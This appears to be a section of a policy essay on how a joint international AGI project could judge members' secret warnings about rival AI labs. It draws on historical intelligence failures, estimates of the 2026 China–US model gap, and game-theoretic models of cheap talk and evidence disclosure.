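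Publications reveal methods, and sometimes a lack of publications is informative too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but he couldn't tell from the missing papers how close they were to building one.

Defectors and whistleblowers can report things that satellites can't detect, such as an unreleased model's test results. But their information may be out of date or limited to one team's work, and a board will seldom have two such sources to compare.

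A joint project would have one more source of evidence, its own records of who uses its models. ChinaTalk relays Anthropic's accusation that Chinese developers made about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to gather training data. One company, MiniMax, made roughly 13 million of them, mostly about coding by AI agents. A project could use such records to see what a rival is trying to learn. They would also help it judge whether the rival could overtake, because a rival that advances by copying the leader has less to copy as it gets closer. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work so closely. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Its report has a classified annex, so an ally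 that doubted the finding could not check all of the evidence.

A rival's reliance on copying the leader is reassuring only while the leader's weights are secure. If the rival stole them, its lag would fall to almost nothing almost immediately, and satellite images of its data centres would not show the change.

### Nuclear and missile estimates that failed

The Manhattan Project began largely from fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and the Allies didn't find out for more than two years. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a scientific intelligence unit that followed the armies into Europe, captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.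 The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb and had not even built a working reactor.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project only to deter Hitler, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Almost nobody followed him. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first bomb that July. A joint AGI project might likewise learn that its alarm about a rival was false and continue anyway, because by then it would have momentum and other reasons to want the result.

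The "missile gap" was a second overestimate. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of an article in Foreign Policy, the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The forecast relied on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. From August 1960, American satellites photographed the missile sites, and in September 1961 an American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had not built as many missiles as it could have. An analyst who infers a secret training run from a rival's chips and power stations is likewise using what the rival could do as evidence of what it is doing.

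American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 they judged that the Soviet Union could not have one before mid-1950 and would most likely have one in mid-1953. It tested one on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the most likely date. The analysts had based their estimate partly on how much uranium ore the Soviet Union could apparently obtain. They also didn't know how much spies inside the Manhattan Project had told the Soviet designers, who could copy a design that already worked. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September, but on 20 September the Central Intelligence Agency repeated the old dates in a memorandum. The shock of the test helped persuade President Truman to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

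These three cases include both overestimates and underestimates. In each, analysts had reasoned from what a rival could make, and they corrected the error only when they got direct evidence, which came from captured papers, photographs and fallout. For AI, the direct evidence would be the model itself. A rival that secretly trained a dangerous model would leave no fallout for an aircraft to collect, so the first clear sign could be the model's use.

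### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company little known outside the industry, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, then the largest such loss in American stock market history, and that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1's release AI's "Sputnik moment". Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion. Part of the shock came from DeepSeek's claim that training the model had cost about $6 million, a figure that covered the final training run of the model underlying R1 but left out earlier research and experiments.

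Later analysis supports about half of the alarm. DeepSeek had found ways to do more with fewer chips, but China had not drawn level with the United States. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models won on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, though they think newer Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks that made American companies rich. 80,000 Hours finds that Chinese models are still about six months behind almost two years later.

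The same thing happened in July 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the 16th, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) a day later. Kimi K3 had beaten two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of front-end coding. Even Moonshot's own results were more mixed than the headline. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counts 35 benchmarks for which the company published results. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on only 12.

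On 23 July 2026, government testers at UK AISI and CAISI reported their results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that required exploiting a flaw in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so about 20 times. These results are preliminary and cover only cyber capabilities. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the lag in overall capability was six months and thought it was at least four.

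The first tests took a week, six days longer than the headline. If an alarm concerns a released model, a board could therefore wait for an independent evaluation and lose very little time.

But a rival can be dangerous while still behind the leader. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks without human help. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that trails the frontier in cyber capability by more than half a year, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. If the members fear one particular capability, they need to know whether the rival has it, which they can't infer from how far the rival lags.

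### How large the gap was in 2026

Several organisations publish estimates of the lag. Most find the date when the leading closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, first performed as well as the newest Chinese or open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the strongest ones in 2026 were Chinese, so the two comparisons largely overlap. In July, CAISI added a second estimate in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

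| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models since January, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | about 6 months |
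| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The overall estimates from 2026 alone range from four to eight months. That four-month difference is longer than the ten weeks of safety tests the members might be arguing about.

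Other measures make the gap look tiny. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst's finding that in October the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench, 3% behind the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best. The Next Web (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. Percentage gaps shrink as models approach full marks, whether or not the gap on harder work shrinks too. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but they scored 44% and 78% respectively on translating software from one programming language to another.

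CAISI handles this by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on θ − δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance, which makes the gap look much larger than 3%.

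The estimates in months also contain errors, some too low and some too high. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that some private tests may overstate it by running Chinese models through services that degrade them. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them. Counting from public release also understates the American lead. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do.

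All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level, which scaling01 distinguishes from how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. A rival seven months behind will take seven months to reach today's frontier only if it moves as fast as the leader did, and at twice that speed it would take three and a half. The rival's speed is also uncertain. The Bloomberg analyst saw the gap at a record low in October, but Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it might widen to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

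None of the 2026 figures suggests that a Chinese developer was close to overtaking. But they do not rule out a secret model, and none directly measures how well a system can do AI research by itself, the capability that would matter most in a breakout.

### What one warning is worth

Suppose a project goes through many alarm periods, times when somebody suspects that a rival is near a dangerous capability. A real breakout is under way in 5% of them. The members' intelligence services issue a warning in 80% of the real cases and in 20% of the others.

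Out of 1,000 alarm periods, 50 contain a real breakout, and 40 of those produce a warning. The other 950 produce 190 false warnings. So 40 of the 230 warnings are true, and the chance that a given warning is true is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.174.

That is just above the break-even chance of 16.7%. If the services issue false warnings in 30% of the quiet periods, only 40 of the 325 warnings are true, and the chance falls to 12.3%. On the scale used for the break-even calculation, where the project's own catastrophe costs 100 points, acting on the warning gains about 0.2 points in the first case and loses about 1.3 in the second. Acting is better than waiting only if the rate of false warnings is below 21%. The board will have records of only a handful of past alarms, and it would need more than a thousand to tell a rate of 20% from one of 22%.

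The starting chance matters even more:

| Alarm periods with a real breakout | Chance that a warning is true, with 20% false warnings | With 30% false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 22.9% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

A member who thinks one alarm in ten is caused by a breakout should act on a warning in either column, while a member who thinks it is one in fifty should ignore the warning in both. They can agree about the quality of the intelligence and still vote differently. Historical cases can't settle which estimate is right, because there are too few of them and people remember the dramatic ones. If skipping tests adds a 15% risk of catastrophe, so that the break-even chance is 50%, a single warning of this quality is almost never enough to justify acting.

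The absence of a warning is more informative than a warning. With the original numbers, a breakout is under way in only 10 of the 770 periods without a warning, or 1.3%. But those ten are a fifth of all real breakouts, and a clause triggered only by a warning would miss them.

A second warning helps a great deal if it comes from an independent source of the same quality. Such a source would confirm 32 of the 40 true warnings and 38 of the 190 false ones, which raises the chance of a real breakout from 17% to 46%. If both services are repeating the same intercepted memo, the second warning adds nothing. To tell which case applies, the members have to know where each report came from, which is usually what an intelligence service is least willing to share.

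## When a member misrepresents its secret intelligence

Intelligence services have good reason to hide their sources, since exposure can get an informant killed. But secrecy also lets a member mislead its partners, even without lying. Suppose the American representative tells the board that a rival will overtake the project within three months.

If American analysts think the rival is two years behind, the representative is lying. Selective disclosure is harder to catch. The representative might show the board an intercepted memo that predicts success by spring but leave out a satellite report that the rival's new data centre has no power, so that everything the board heard would be true. If the analysts had called three months possible and the representative told the board it was certain, the representative would be overstating their confidence. If the analysts believe the three-month estimate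 and are wrong, they have made an honest error, like the American estimates of Soviet missiles.

Whether a member is lying or honestly mistaken, the other members see a warning they can't check. The distinction still matters when they write the rules, because a penalty meant for liars may make honest analysts afraid to report what they find.

### Why private information and exaggeration go together

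In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight when war destroys things they could have divided by agreement. He found it incomplete to answer, as was common, that each government knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, because the two could tell each other. However, a government with private information usually also has a reason to misrepresent it. A government that would fight and one that is bluffing both gain by announcing that they would fight, so the other side learns nothing from the announcement.

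On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders had expected Russia to bluster and gave it little weight.

An announcement is more believable when the announcer also does something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops. A member of a joint project could similarly back up its alarm by accepting a loss. For example, the United States might offer to give up some of its votes for a year if an audit later found that it had misdescribed its evidence. Asking the project to skip its safety tests wouldn't make the alarm more believable in this way, because a member that wanted the tests gone anyway would ask for the same thing.

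Proof would work better than a costly signal, but it can destroy the advantage it reveals. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan could not correct them by explaining its war plans, because that would have helped Russia prepare. Fearon notes that the British, who had recently become Japan's allies, judged its strength better than other Europeans did. A member with a spy inside a rival's laboratory faces the same problem as Japan, because the best proof of the threat would also show the rival where to look for the spy.

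*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient. Similarly, a member's motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that it has exaggerated. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's ideas to states racing towards superintelligence and puts more weight on his other mechanism, rivals' inability to commit to a deal. Members of a joint project at least have a treaty to bind them. They also share most of their interests, so their warnings to each other should be more informative than threats between enemies.

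### How much a hawkish member can say and still be believed

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information an informed sender conveys to a receiver when their interests overlap only partly. In their model, the receiver gets the sender's message and then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk if they are free to send and nobody can check them.

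Suppose the rival's threat is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The board chooses a response on the same scale, where 0 means carrying on as normal and 1 means suspending every check. The other members want the response to equal the threat. One hawkish member knows the threat and wants a response 0.1 above it. Everyone knows about this bias, and everyone is less happy the further the response is from the one they want.

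A member can be biased without being dishonest. In the earlier break-even calculation, a member that considered a rival's success as bad as the project's own catastrophe would act when the chance of a breakout was 10%, while the others would wait until it reached 17%.

Suppose first that the hawkish member reports an exact figure and the others believe it. When the threat is 0.5, the member reports 0.6 to get the response it wants. The others expect this and subtract 0.1, so the member reports 0.7. The others therefore can't trust exact figures, because the member can always get a slightly better response by reporting a slightly higher one.

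Vaguer messages can survive. Let the member say only "low" or "high", with a cut-off *c* between them. On hearing "low", the others know that the threat lies somewhere between 0 and *c*, so they choose the midpoint, *c*/2. On hearing "high", they choose the midpoint of the rest, (1 + *c*)/2. For both words to be honest, a member that sees a threat of exactly *c* must not care which one it says. The response it wants, *c* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses on offer:

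*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = 0.25 + *c*/2.

This gives *c* = 0.3, with responses of 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". At a threat of 0.3, the member wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 from each of these. At a threat of 0.2, it wants 0.3, which is closer to the response to "low". The member tells the truth because the only exaggeration available would produce a much stronger response than it wants.

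The drawback of this honesty is that "high" covers too wide a range of threats. The board chooses 0.65 whether the threat is 0.35 or 0.95, so it overreacts by 0.30 in the first case and underreacts by 0.30 in the second. The member can't credibly add that a threat is especially serious, because it would say so every time.

Dean (2017) derives in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that a scale of three believable levels needs a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25, even two levels fail. The cut-off between "low" and "high" falls to 0, the board's two responses would be 0 and 0.5, and a member facing no threat would want 0.25, halfway between them. The member would say "high" for any threat above zero, so the word would carry no information and the board would choose 0.5 whatever it heard. Dean adds that the board may ignore the member even when the bias is small, because a member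 that expects to be ignored has no reason to choose its words carefully, which in turn gives the board no reason to listen.

In the next table, damage is the average squared distance between the response and the threat. A board that hears nothing and always chooses 0.5 scores 0.083.

| Bias | Believable levels | Cut-offs | Error if the board decides after hearing the member | Error if the member decides |
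|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The last column shows that, with a bias of 0.1, the other members would do better to let the hawkish member choose the response than to keep the decision with the board. That member would always overreact by 0.1, but the error would be smaller than if the board decided based on one vague word. Capping the member's choice at 0.9 would help slightly more, cutting the error from 0.010 to just under 0.009. *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2023) reaches a related result for decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown. Its model has an equilibrium in which the expert's advice leads to exactly the action the expert would have taken with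 full authority.

But the table assumes that the member's preferred action increases with the threat. A member that wanted to end its partners' vetoes would choose 1 whatever the rival was doing, and the error would then be 0.333, four times the error from ignoring the member. The case for letting one member trigger the suspension therefore depends on its motive, which the others can't observe. The model also leaves out irreversible actions. If a board overreacts by releasing an AI system's weights, it can't correct that later.

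### When the member can prove its claims

The result changes if the member can prove its claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second family of models, in which the informed side can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose the hawkish member has documents that establish the exact threat, and everybody knows it has them. If the threat is 0.9, the member shows the documents because it wants a strong response. Silence then suggests a threat below 0.9, so a member with proof of 0.8 shows it too, rather than let the others assume something lower. The same reasoning applies at every lower level, until silence means that there is no threat. The board therefore learns the exact threat, provided it treats missing documents as evidence that the threat is low.

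Secrecy about sources breaks this chain, because a silent member may have strong evidence that it can't reveal. Suppose that the documents would expose a source in half of all cases, and that the member always wants the strongest response it can get. The member then stays silent whenever it has a source to protect, and the threat in those cases averages 0.5. It also stays silent when it could show its documents but they are weak. The board's best response to silence is about 0.41. A member whose secret source puts the threat at 0.95 gets that response, and so does a member hiding proof that the threat is 0.1. Even if only one case in ten involves a secret source, the best response to silence is still 0.24. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that full truth-telling breaks down when there is uncertainty about what the other side knows.

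A member with weak evidence benefits from saying "We can't show you without endangering our source," but members with strong evidence sometimes have to say it too. The board should want fewer situations in which any member can make this claim.

### Curveball and the case against Iraq

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. The BND passed almost 100 reports based on his account to American military intelligence, where he had the code name Curveball. But it would not let the Americans question him directly, and it could not verify his claims.

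In the autumn of 2002 a German official warned the head of the CIA's European division that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. Officers in that division took the warning seriously, but the CIA's weapons analysts didn't, because they found Curveball's story detailed and technically plausible. In their joint estimate that October, the American intelligence agencies stated as fact that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents.

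On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the case to the United Nations Security Council. He had spent days at the CIA cutting claims he distrusted, and he told the Council that he was giving it "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". He described an eyewitness who had supervised one of the mobile plants, and said three other sources supported the account. The eyewitness was Curveball, and nobody had told Powell about the doubts over him. American military intelligence had labelled one of the other sources a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody had connected that notice with the claims in the speech.

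United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002. Three days after the speech, they searched a site Curveball had named and found nothing to support his story. On 7 March their head, Hans Blix, told the Council they had found no evidence of mobile weapons plants. The invasion began on 20 March. American investigators later found no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons and no mobile laboratories for making them. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

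This claim involved nearly every kind of misrepresentation. Curveball lied about it. Officials who knew of the German doubts failed to pass them on to Powell, so he heard a selective version. Powell then presented the claim with far more confidence than the evidence supported, apparently in good faith. A treaty that punished governments for lying would not have caught anyone involved, because the liar was an asylum seeker.

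The American WMD Commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgments, but said analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. The commission had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence, but the Senate Intelligence Committee examined this in 2008. It found that politicians' statements about weapons generally matched the agencies' estimates, though some left out serious disagreements between agencies. It also found that the intelligence did not support claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

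In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016. It found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier that the government published in September 2002. But in his foreword Tony Blair had called it "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The inquiry concluded that the intelligence had not established this, that the officials responsible should have told him so, and that nobody had challenged assessments that needed challenging. (Whether the war was lawful is a separate question.)

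Critics of these findings point to the minutes of a July 2002 meeting in Downing Street. According to the minutes, the head of the British foreign intelligence service had returned from Washington with the impression that officials there were fixing the intelligence and facts around the policy. The minutes contradict the findings less than they seem to, because analysts who know what their government has decided may spend less effort on doubts that nobody wants to hear, even without an improper order. A joint project that only asked whether anyone had ordered analysts to change their conclusions would miss most of this kind of pressure.

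### The warnings about Ukraine

The next time the United States and Britain asked their allies to believe a warning this serious, they were right. From November 2021 they told other NATO members that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. In early December American officials gave journalists an intelligence document, with satellite photographs, describing preparations for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the British government named a politician it believed Moscow was considering as Ukraine's new leader. In February the Americans announced that Russia had planned to stage and film a fake attack as a pretext for war. A reporter asked a State Department spokesman for evidence of the video, and the spokesman replied, in effect, that the announcement was the evidence.

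France and Germany doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion of Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said French intelligence had expected an invasion to damage Russia so much that it would choose another option. The head of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began on 24 February 2022 and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president had publicly played down the danger in January. Faulty American intelligence before the Iraq war was part of the reason for the scepticism, as US Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged to the Security Council a week before the invasion.

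Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans saw a threat near the top of the scale, but many allies treated it as merely "high" because the Americans had exaggerated before and were known to be hawkish. This is the cheap-talk model's second error. Public satellite photographs proved that the troops were there, which the French never disputed. The French disagreed with the Americans about what Vladimir Putin intended, and no photograph could show that. Evidence about an AI rival would often have the same limit. A board might accept that a data centre exists and still disagree about whether its owner plans to use the resulting model against anyone.

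In 2022 the Americans and British made specific predictions that everybody could check within weeks, which Powell's speech had not done. Blinken told the Council what he expected to happen, beginning with a pretext, and challenged Russia to announce that it would not invade. A member that raises an alarm about a rival could likewise name events that it expects within a fortnight, such as a particular model appearing on the rival's internal systems or a cluster of chips going offline for a training run. The board would need time to check these forecasts, but they would reveal less than raw intelligence. Being right on one question doesn't guarantee being right on the next, however. American officials who had correctly predicted the invasion also expected Kyiv to fall within days.

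The two cases support opposite rules. Requiring the board to satisfy every sceptical ally before acting would have led it to ignore the warning about Ukraine, but trusting the member with the largest intelligence service would have led it to act on Curveball.

### Pooling intelligence and inspecting suspected sites

MIRI's draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, written by Scher and colleagues, has the most detailed proposal for sharing secret information about AI. Under Article X, governments keep doing their own spying and pass what they find to an Information Consolidation division, which must protect their secrets. The division also takes reports from whistleblowers, to whom member governments must offer asylum. The treaty guarantees only the United States and China unfiltered access to everything its technical body receives, so that each can reach its own conclusions.

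A member can request a challenge inspection when there is credible information about dangerous activity. The Executive Council must approve the request by consensus. The host government then has 24 hours to give access, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. The requesting and host governments must both approve the inspectors. No member has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

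Iraq is good evidence for inspections. Inspectors checked Curveball's claim on the ground before the war and reached the right answer, which analysts in Washington had missed. Governments could have used it if they had been willing to wait for it.

Article X would be less useful to a joint project facing an outside rival, because an outsider has signed nothing and can refuse entry. North Korea had signed a safeguards agreement and still refused a special inspection in 1993, after intelligence from other states had pointed to undeclared plutonium. In MIRI's design, the United States or China could use its council veto to block an inspection of its own laboratories. Article X also sets no penalty for requesting an inspection on false grounds, though the annual limit would at least stop a member from harassing a rival with endless requests.

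The pool depends on governments contributing to it. Intelligence services commonly share reports on condition that the recipient won't pass them on without the originator's permission, and Scher and colleagues suggest adapting this practice. It protects sources, but it would also let a member enter a report in the pool while keeping sceptics away from the material behind it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that extra informants can leave the listener worse off when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because each informant has less reason to disclose if it expects others to do so. When concealing or falsifying information is burdensome instead, more disclosure by one informant encourages more from the others. The treaty should therefore make sharing easy and safe, for instance with a secure reading room and strict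 rules against leaks, and make concealment difficult and risky.

An impartial office would add very little if it only relayed messages, so it has to be able to check claims. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, find that random error in the messages can improve on direct talk, and that the right amount of error can do as well as the best possible mediator. A member risks less by telling the truth when its message may not arrive exactly as sent. But with a bias of 0.1, the best possible mediator reduces the board's error only from 0.031 to 0.030.

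### Separate analysts and access to raw evidence

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the people who track foreign AI progress to be strictly separate from the people who build AGI, because developers could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. She suggests an office in the American defence department for the tracking. She also wants a risk monitoring team that only estimates the danger from the project's own models and doesn't decide what to do about it. Deciding involves value judgments, which can distort the estimate if the same people do both.

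Her intelligence division doesn't quite follow this principle, because it would also write the plans for crises such as China achieving AGI. People who have spent two years preparing a response to a Chinese breakout may be quicker to see one. Separating planning from intelligence estimates would fit her argument better.

Separating the intelligence office from the developers also does not address governments' bias, since Hastings-Woodhouse designed the separation for a purely American project. The CIA analysts who trusted Curveball had no weapons programme of their own to promote. In a joint project, an intelligence office staffed only by Americans could be independent of the engineers and still tell the US government what it wanted to hear. The office would need staff from several members, including some that oppose the clause.

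Those members would also need access to raw evidence. A finished assessment may describe a source as reliable even though the raw file shows that nobody has met him, that he wants asylum, and that the service that found him has doubts. The treaty could let each founder name two cleared analysts, and require any member that raises an alarm to show them the underlying reports, the history of each source and the evidence on the other side. The analysts would tell the board whether the material supports the claim without disclosing it. A member that refused could still make its case but could not use that evidence to invoke the fast-track clause.

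One of these analysts might leak, which could get an informant killed or end the only source of information on a rival's laboratory. If nine founders had two analysts each, 18 people would have access. The risk is smaller if only two or three sceptical founders can see any one file, and the project will already have trusted its members with parts of the key to its model weights. Still, under a rule of this kind, a member will sometimes withhold a genuine warning because it won't risk the source.

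The sceptics should also choose their analysts for expertise. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* identifies conditions in which a listener choosing between advisers should take the more expert one, however much that adviser's interests differ from the listener's. A sceptical ally may learn more from technical intercepts if it sends a well-informed hawk whose bias it knows than if it sends a diplomat.

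### Penalties for false claims

Punishing every warning that proves wrong would be a mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 alarm periods, 190 of the 230 warnings were honest mistakes. A member that faced punishment for 83% of its warnings would stop giving them, including the 40 true ones.

The project could instead punish members for misdescribing their evidence. A member raising an alarm would sign a statement of what its analysts concluded, how confident they were, how many independent sources they had and any known doubts. Auditors would later compare the statement with the files. Under this rule, an American government that left out the German doubts about Curveball would have broken the treaty, even if it believed the laboratories existed. Analysts who recorded their doubts and turned out to be wrong would not be punished.

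Even a cost of lying would help least with the most serious threats, where the project most needs accurate reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* presents a model in which this cost makes modest claims more informative, but members with serious threats to report all choose the top of the scale, where they can't exaggerate further. The board would still struggle to tell a very serious threat from an extreme one.

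Penalties would also be hard to enforce, because the United States could veto its own punishment under the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI. The penalty would therefore have to follow automatically from the auditors' finding. For example, the member could lose the right to invoke the clause for two years. Even then, a member that expected to control AGI within months might not care what auditors found afterwards. Penalties are more useful against officials who slant the evidence in an ordinary crisis than against a government that is trying to seize the project.

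### Team B and the choice of rival analysts

A board could also ask a second team to study the same evidence and argue with the first. In 1976 the CIA tried this after outside advisers complained that its estimates of Soviet forces were too complacent. Its director, George H. W. Bush, approved three panels of outside experts, one each on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel on objectives, which became famous as Team B.

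The outsiders had access to the CIA's secret files. They also had reason to doubt the official estimates, because in the 1960s American estimates had repeatedly understated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. But the organisers deliberately picked members who took a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, as Team B's own report stated, and nobody set up a panel of people who thought the official estimates exaggerated the threat.

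Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the Soviet air force might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was roughly 235. When the team found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. This kind of reasoning can't be disproved, because it counts missing evidence in favour of the threat. It would be especially tempting with AI, where a secret training run really might leave no visible trace.

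The findings reached the press within weeks and helped opponents of arms control make their case. Some of Team B's defenders argue that its purpose was to challenge the CIA's assumptions about Soviet thinking, and that counting bombers is an unfair test. But the bomber forecast is one of the few claims that could be checked against later evidence, and it was about twice the actual number, an error in the direction one would expect given how the members were chosen.

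If a hawkish member can choose the second team, the board will get the same bias from both teams and may mistake their agreement for confirmation. The members most doubtful of an alarm should choose the second team, and both teams should have to state in advance what evidence would change their minds. Team B could not have done this on submarine detection, because it had already counted the absence of evidence as a reason for concern.

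## How race language turns a rival into an emergency

Team B and its critics argued about facts, such as how many bombers the Soviet Union would build. A board that agreed on every fact about a rival would still have to decide whether those facts amounted to an emergency. International relations scholars use the term "securitization" for the process by which people come to treat an issue as an emergency.

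Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually a political leader, claims that something will not survive unless people act at once. The threatened thing, or "referent object", might be a state, a culture or an ecosystem. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can use measures that the normal rules would forbid. Until then, the claim is only a "securitizing move". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes a description of securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

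When the American representative gives the board the three-month warning, the representative is the speaker, the members' security is the referent object, and the board is the audience. The extraordinary measures are the early deployment and the attack on the rival's data centres.

Securitizing a threat differs from lying about it mainly in that a securitizing claim can be true. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* describes security as "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". Auditors can check "the rival is three months away" against a member's intelligence files, but not "so there is no time for a vote", which is a judgment about what the board should do. A penalty for misdescribing evidence would therefore not apply to a member that reported its evidence accurately but exaggerated what followed from it.

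*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats are easier to securitize than familiar ones because nobody has direct experience that contradicts them. Its familiar case is everyday commercial AI. Board members who use a coding assistant every day can judge an alarming claim about coding assistants, but they have no experience of an AI breakout to judge a claim about one.

### How to tell when an audience has accepted

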